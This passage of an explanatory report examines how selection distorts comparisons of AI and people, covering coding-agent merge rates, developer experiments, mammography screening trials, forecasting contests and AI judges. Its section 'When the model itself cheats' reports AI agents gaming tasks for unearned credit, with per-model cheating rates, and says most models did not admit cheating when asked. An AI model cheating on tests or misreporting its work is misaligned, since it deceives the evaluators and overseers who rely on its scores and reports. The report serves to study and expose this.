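More recent merge rates are higher. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a 2026 tracker, reports 91.5% for Claude Code, 87.1% for Codex and 80.5% for Copilot. The agents have certainly improved, but the earlier study covered only projects with more than 100 stars (a sign of popularity), so the increase is not a reliable measure of progress. Amplifying also warns that a high merge rate with few reviews means the agent's work was merged without independent approval.

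### Agents and people in the same projects

Comparisons of merge rates that pool different projects can favor either AI agents or human developers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that agents' pull requests had a 64 to 68% chance of being merged, depending on the quarter, while the human merge rate was 84 to 86%. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) found that one group of agents had a higher merge rate than humans.

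One study covered 349,156 pull requests for infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access rights. Some came openly from AI agents. Others came from developers' own accounts, but their commits contained traces of an agent. Projects merged 87.4% of these undisclosed agent requests and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repository, however, the merge rate for undisclosed requests was 4.0 percentage points lower than for human ones. Their higher overall rate was therefore largely due to which repositories people used the agents in.

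Requests from disclosed agents were 8.4 percentage points less likely to succeed than human requests for the same type of change in the same repository. Agents created new infrastructure more often than people did (34.0% of requests against 21.4%), but the comparison already accounts for this difference in the type of change.

Size is harder to deal with. Agents' pull requests were about four times as large as human ones, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research that found larger changes are less likely to be accepted. Barrak and colleagues adjusted for size. This is fair if agents were given bigger jobs, but if they wrote four times as much code as the job needed, the adjustment hides a fault, just as adjusting for pneumonia caught in hospital hides poor care.

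A lower merge rate does not necessarily mean worse code. Barrak and colleagues compared one aspect of quality, settings that tend to waste computing resources, in 2,645 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories. Agents introduced such settings in 10.4% of their requests and people in 10.3%.

The human comparison group is also hard to isolate. About a third of the requests that appeared to come from people came from conventional automation, such as bots that update software libraries. Barrak and colleagues removed those, but they could not identify developers who had used AI without leaving a trace.

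### What acceptance and rejection mean

An agent can raise its merge rate by working in projects that accept most agents' requests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to fix slow code. It found that 33% of the fixes succeeded in projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' requests, compared with 84% in projects that had merged more than 90%. Part of this difference may reflect easier work or better users.

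Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agents and people in 280 repositories, using data from January to July 2025. The variation between repositories in how long requests took to resolve was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (uncertainty range 1.41 to 2.18). Rejections also varied more between repositories for agents than for people. Knowing the repository therefore helps more in predicting what will happen to an agent's request than to a person's.

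The speed of some merges also makes it unclear whether anyone checked the code. In the wider dataset that Russo used, 57.7% of the agents' merged requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Agents' requests were also about three times as likely as human ones to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. The developer may have checked the code in private, or nobody may have checked it, but the merge rate counts both cases as successes.

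A merge rate gives the agent full credit for work that people finished. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and found that 45.1% of the merged ones had needed further changes.

Rejections can be equally misleading in the other direction. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 cases to find out why maintainers had decided as they did. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% resulted from the project's workflow constraints, and the rest had no visible reason. If a third of the rejections in a sample with a 70% merge rate were unrelated to code quality, excluding them would raise the rate to about 78%.

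### Tasks that developers kept out of an experiment

Random assignment avoids many of these problems, but only for the tasks that enter the experiment. As described earlier, developers withheld some tasks from METR's experiment. This probably made AI look less useful than it was, although the developers were not trying to influence the result.

METR's first study, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower (uncertainty range 2 to 39%). Ten of those developers also took part in the later experiment, where they were an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower.

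A hypothetical example using METR's estimate of a 4% speed-up for new recruits shows how much the missing tasks could matter. A developer has 80 tasks that each take ten hours without AI and 9.6 hours with it. The developer keeps another 20 tasks out of the study, each of which takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks in the experiment | 800 | 768 | 4% |
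| 20 withheld tasks | 400 | 40 | 90% |
| All 100 tasks | 1,200 | 808 | 33% |

The 33% is too high if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on any of the withheld tasks. Some developers told METR that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, so time saved does not equal value gained. METR also cautions that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more to refuse. Others joined but left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Excluding the unfinished tasks from the analysis could undo the balance that random assignment had created.

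METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding any. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### When the model itself cheats

So far people have done the selecting, but an AI agent can also game a test itself by getting credit for a task it hasn't really done.

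The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
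|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of models with similar rates is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The rates depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they do not measure how often the same agents would cheat in ordinary work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

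Cheating can greatly inflate a headline rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% honestly. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Increasingly strict warnings against cheating reduced it but did not stop it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

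A vendor that publishes only its best result misleads readers by leaving out the others, even if that result is genuine. Publishing every result would fix this, but it would not fix cheating by a model, which makes the individual results wrong. Someone has to inspect how the model got each result, and the vendor may not know that the model cheated.

The two problems can also combine. Suppose one version of a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, and another solves 40 but gets credit for 20 more by cheating. A developer who tests both and releases the higher scorer will unintentionally choose the one that cheats.

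## Comparisons that make selection visible

Readers can rarely tell from a final success rate which cases someone refused, which versions a developer discarded or where an agent cheated. Whoever runs a comparison can prevent much of this by deciding beforehand which cases count and following all of them to the end.

### A higher rate and a worse service

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company. Its AI system takes 700 cases and resolves 630, or 90%. Staff take the other 300 and resolve 210, or 70%. Before the company bought the system, staff handled every case and resolved 85%, including 640 of the 700 that the system would now take.

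| | Cases | Resolved with the AI system | Resolved by staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI system takes | 700 | 630 (90.0%) | 640 (91.4%) |
| Cases it leaves to staff | 300 | 210 (70.0%) | 210 (70.0%) |
| All arrivals | 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 850 (85.0%) |

The system's 90% resolution rate is higher than both the staff's current 70% and their old 85%, yet the company resolves ten fewer cases than before. Both staff figures include the 300 hard cases, which the system does not handle. On the cases it takes, its rate is 1.4 points lower than the staff's was. The company may still consider the change worthwhile, since staff handle 70% fewer conversations and the overall resolution rate falls by only one point.

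The 640 is the hardest number to obtain, because the company can't serve the same customer both with and without the AI system. It could randomly assign incoming customers to two groups, one served with the system and one by staff alone. It would also run the system on the staff-only group, hiding the output from staff, to record which cases the system would have taken.

The silent run makes the trial much smaller. Without it, the company would need about 20,500 arrivals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 84%. If it compares only the cases that the system takes or would have taken, about 9,200 arrivals per group are enough, because the remaining cases add only chance variation. It should still check the remaining cases, because clumsy handovers could make staff less successful with them.

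### Steps from arrival to audit

Each of the following steps prevents a particular fault, and some cost far more than others.

| Step | Fault it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List every case on arrival | Dropping cases once they go badly | Record-keeping, and rules for spam and duplicates |
| Give both sides the same cases, or assign cases at random | One side getting easier work | Duplicated work, or some people getting the worse service |
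| Follow cases that the AI system withholds or transfers | Losing sight of failures after a handover | Linking records between the system and staff |
| Publish coverage beside accuracy | Raising accuracy by answering less | Almost nothing |
| Report each stratum, and an overall rate for a declared standard case mix | Mistaking a change in cases for a change in performance | Agreeing on strata, and small numbers in some of them |
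| Calculate how large a hidden difference would overturn the result | Too much confidence in comparisons without random assignment | Some analysis |
| Audit random samples, including cases nobody flagged | Counting failures as successes | Expert time |

The RAVE checklist for automated cars includes some of the same points. Listing cases on arrival matters most, because every later step depends on a complete list. If the company cannot find out what happened to transferred cases, it can at least publish the best and worst possible totals.

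A standard case mix helps the company compare one year with another. Suppose hard cases grow from 30% to 40% of arrivals. The share resolved falls from 84% to 82%, although neither the system nor the staff have become worse. If the company recalculates the rate for the original mix, it stays at 84%. As with a risk model, the company has to declare the mix before it sees the results.

### Mammograms assigned at random

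Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial protected the comparison from selection.

Every woman eligible for screening at four sites could take part. Of the 106,106 who came, only 172 declined. The hospital's image system assigned each examination to a group at random after a radiographer had taken the pictures, so neither the woman nor the radiographer could influence the assignment. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations that scored below 10, and two read the rest. The radiologists knew which group they were reading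 for, but they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

The software failed on 342 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists read those in the usual way. The researchers still counted these examinations in the AI group. Without them, the results would have covered AI-supported screening only when the AI worked.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

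| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

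The trial was designed to show that AI would not make interval cancers more than 20% more frequent. It narrowly succeeded, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it did not show that AI reduces them. The strongest result is that with AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because the AI also changed the denominator, the total number of cancers counted. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard-reading group. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 and 355, although two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of women with cancer. Chance could explain some of the difference. The AI group's extra cancers probably also include some that would otherwise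 have appeared after the two years, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. If both groups had the same cancer rate over the two years, about 356 women in the AI group would have had cancer. With 82 missed, sensitivity would be 77%, and its advantage over standard reading would shrink from 6.7 points to about three.

The extra detections could still be the most valuable part of the result, because finding a cancer years early may save a life. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient). The interval cancer rate avoids the shifting denominator because it is calculated over every woman screened.

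MASAI compared two ways of running a screening service. Radiologists made the final decision in both, so the trial does not show how the AI would do alone. Hernström and colleagues also note that they tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine, in a programme that recalls few women for further tests.

The researchers are now running the AI on the control group's examinations too. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that this would let them compare the two groups separately on low-risk and high-risk examinations. The company in the example needs the same kind of silent run.

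### When radiologists choose which cases get AI

A German study of 461,818 women shows how much harder the analysis is without random assignment. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI-supported viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer.

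| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Women recalled for tests, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled for tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Adjustment more than doubled the lead in cancers found and removed the excess of recalls. It accounted for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists had read the images. The researchers could adjust well because they had run the AI on every examination, including those where nobody saw its output. The AI had classed 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal and 53.3% in the control group, so the radiologists' choices had made the groups different.

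Something else could still differ between the groups. If a hidden factor multiplies the risk of cancer by k, and affects a share p1 of the AI group and p0 of the control group, it would by itself make the AI group's cancer rate higher by a ratio of

(1 + p1 × (k − 1)) / (1 + p0 × (k − 1))

Suppose the factor triples the risk and affects 10% of the control group. It would have to affect about 21% of the AI group to account for the whole adjusted increase of 17.6%, which seems unlikely. But the uncertainty range for the increase starts at 5.7%, and the factor would have to affect only 13% of the AI group to account for an increase of that size.

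Eisemann and colleagues checked for bias differently, by repeating the analysis with a placebo that should have no effect in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8% and concluded that no bias remained, but the uncertainty range of −9.9% to +11.6% is also consistent with a moderate bias. The rise in detection in the randomized Swedish trial is more reassuring, although that trial used different software. Vara, the company that makes the German software, took part in Eisemann and colleagues' study.

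### Forecasters and bots on the same questions

Forecasting makes a fair comparison easier, because a person and a bot can both answer the same question without affecting the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. For each yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b / h)

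where b is the probability the bots gave to "yes" and h is the professionals' probability. A score below zero means that the professionals did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the professionals gave the right answer a probability of 70%, that gap would put the bots at 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which would have put the bots at about 57%.

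Metaculus also chooses the bot team well. In the spring 2026 round, it ranked the bots on 198 questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the ten best with the professionals on 99 others. If it had picked the ten best on the shared questions, their scores would have included the luck that got them picked, as does the score of the best of many private versions on Chatbot Arena. Metaculus drew the shared questions at random and hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

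One of the two teams could still be moderately better than the other despite the summer result, because the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports implies an uncertainty of roughly six points either way. The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The ten-bot team is the right comparator for someone who wants the best available forecast, but its score is weak evidence of how a bot chosen at random would perform.

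When both sides answer the same questions, neither gets easier ones, but somebody still chooses the questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that all of Metaculus's questions are short-term, which limits the conclusions. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, but the objection is sound. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results from a separate test, with its own questions, that compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

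### Describing the people in a comparison

Readers also need to know which people the AI system was compared with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, and its rules on human baselines would suit most other fields. Under these rules, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and their results. Developers should also describe any differences between the people's test and the model's, and justify summarizing people's scores with anything other than the average or the measure used for the model.

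The resources matter a great deal, as they did for the doctors whom Microsoft tested with and without references.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as experts' judgement or earlier models' scores. This exception is sensible because recruiting enough specialists may be impossible for some tests.

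*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. Developers' reporting may have improved since. A complete description lets a reader notice when a developer has chosen a bad group of people for the comparison, but it does not make the comparison fair.

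### Cases that nobody flagged

An audit limited to complaints or suspicious cases will miss failures that nobody noticed. Suppose reviewers reread a random 100 of the 630 cases that the company's AI system counted as resolved, and find that five were not. The best estimate is then about 32 false successes among the 630, with a range of 10 to 71, and the system's success rate falls from 90% to about 85.5%. If reviewers find no false successes in 100 cases, up to 3% of the 630 could still be false. Ruling out more than 1% takes about 300 cases. Reviewers also need to check the staff's successes by the same standard, or the audit will itself bias the comparison.

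Companies increasingly leave such checks to an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, explain why people still have to read cases the judge passed. In their example, an AI system writes up a doctor's visit but leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge whose criteria do not mention follow-up instructions could pass the note. Adding such a criterion may not help, because in one study AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed.

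High agreement with doctors can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge grades 100 notes, passes five unsafe ones and wrongly rejects five safe ones. It agrees with doctors on the other 90. If 50 of the notes were unsafe, the judge caught 45 of them, but if only five were unsafe, it caught none.

Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians review a random sample of unflagged cases and some cases where the judge and a clinician agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The reviewers should not see the judge's verdict. In a study of mammogram reading, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

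The problem gets worse when a company uses the judge to improve its product. A team that tries many instructions for its AI system and keeps the highest-scoring one will also favour errors the judge overlooks. In one study, a new instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and by 13.1 according to another, while correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues want a company to compare the changed system with the old one on a sealed set of cases that nobody used during development. Independent reviewers should assess both without knowing which is which. Once the results start to guide further changes, the set is no longer independent and the company needs new cases.

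Abou Mrad and colleagues say the feasibility and benefits of these proposed requirements still need testing. One author co-founded a company that develops accountability tools for clinical AI. The case for random review does not depend on their evidence, though, because a judge cannot flag a failure it does not detect.

### Cost, practicality and safe limits

Full reporting is expensive, mostly because of expert review and randomized trials. A company can count arrivals and coverage from its ordinary records. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest demanding more evidence when a system could do more harm, reaches more people or would be hard to withdraw. By that standard, a chatbot that resets passwords needs only a modest audit.

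Delay may be a bigger drawback than expense. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, by which time much newer AI was available. Researchers can quickly run a newer version on stored images whose outcomes they know. But Eisemann and colleagues point out that stored data cannot show what further tests would have found in women whom only the AI flags. Stored images also cannot show how radiologists would respond to the newer version's advice.

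Randomization can also be impractical. Some of the developers METR approached refused to do half their work without AI, and a company that has dismissed most of its staff cannot send half its customers to people, though it may be able to send a few. If a company with 100,000 arrivals a month sent staff a random 5% of the cases its AI system would have taken, the staff would handle 3,500 extra conversations, enough to estimate the system's shortfall of 1.4 points to within about one point either way. Without even that much randomization, the company would have to rely on adjustment and on calculating how much a hidden difference could change the result, as in the German study.

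Counting every handover to staff as a failure rewards guessing, just as accuracy over all cases does, so it can penalize safe limits on use. Suppose the company's system starts handing its 50 least certain cases to staff. The system had resolved 25 of them, and staff resolve 35. Ten more cases are resolved, but the system's score falls because the 25 it used to resolve now count as failures.

| | Before the change | After the change |
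|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 65% |
| AI system's success rate on cases it takes | 90.0% | 93.1% |
| AI system's successes as a share of all arrivals | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| Cases resolved by the system or staff | 84.0% | 85.0% |

The third row counts handovers as failures, so its result gets worse even though customers are better off. The last row counts each customer's final outcome, so it improves only if staff resolve more of the transferred cases than the system would have. This measure comes closest to rewarding total benefit instead of average results.

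Slow or badly trained staff would lower the total in the last row, and a vendor might object that its product is being blamed for them. Comparing the total with that of a randomly chosen group served by the same staff without AI largely answers this objection, because weak staff would lower that group's total too.
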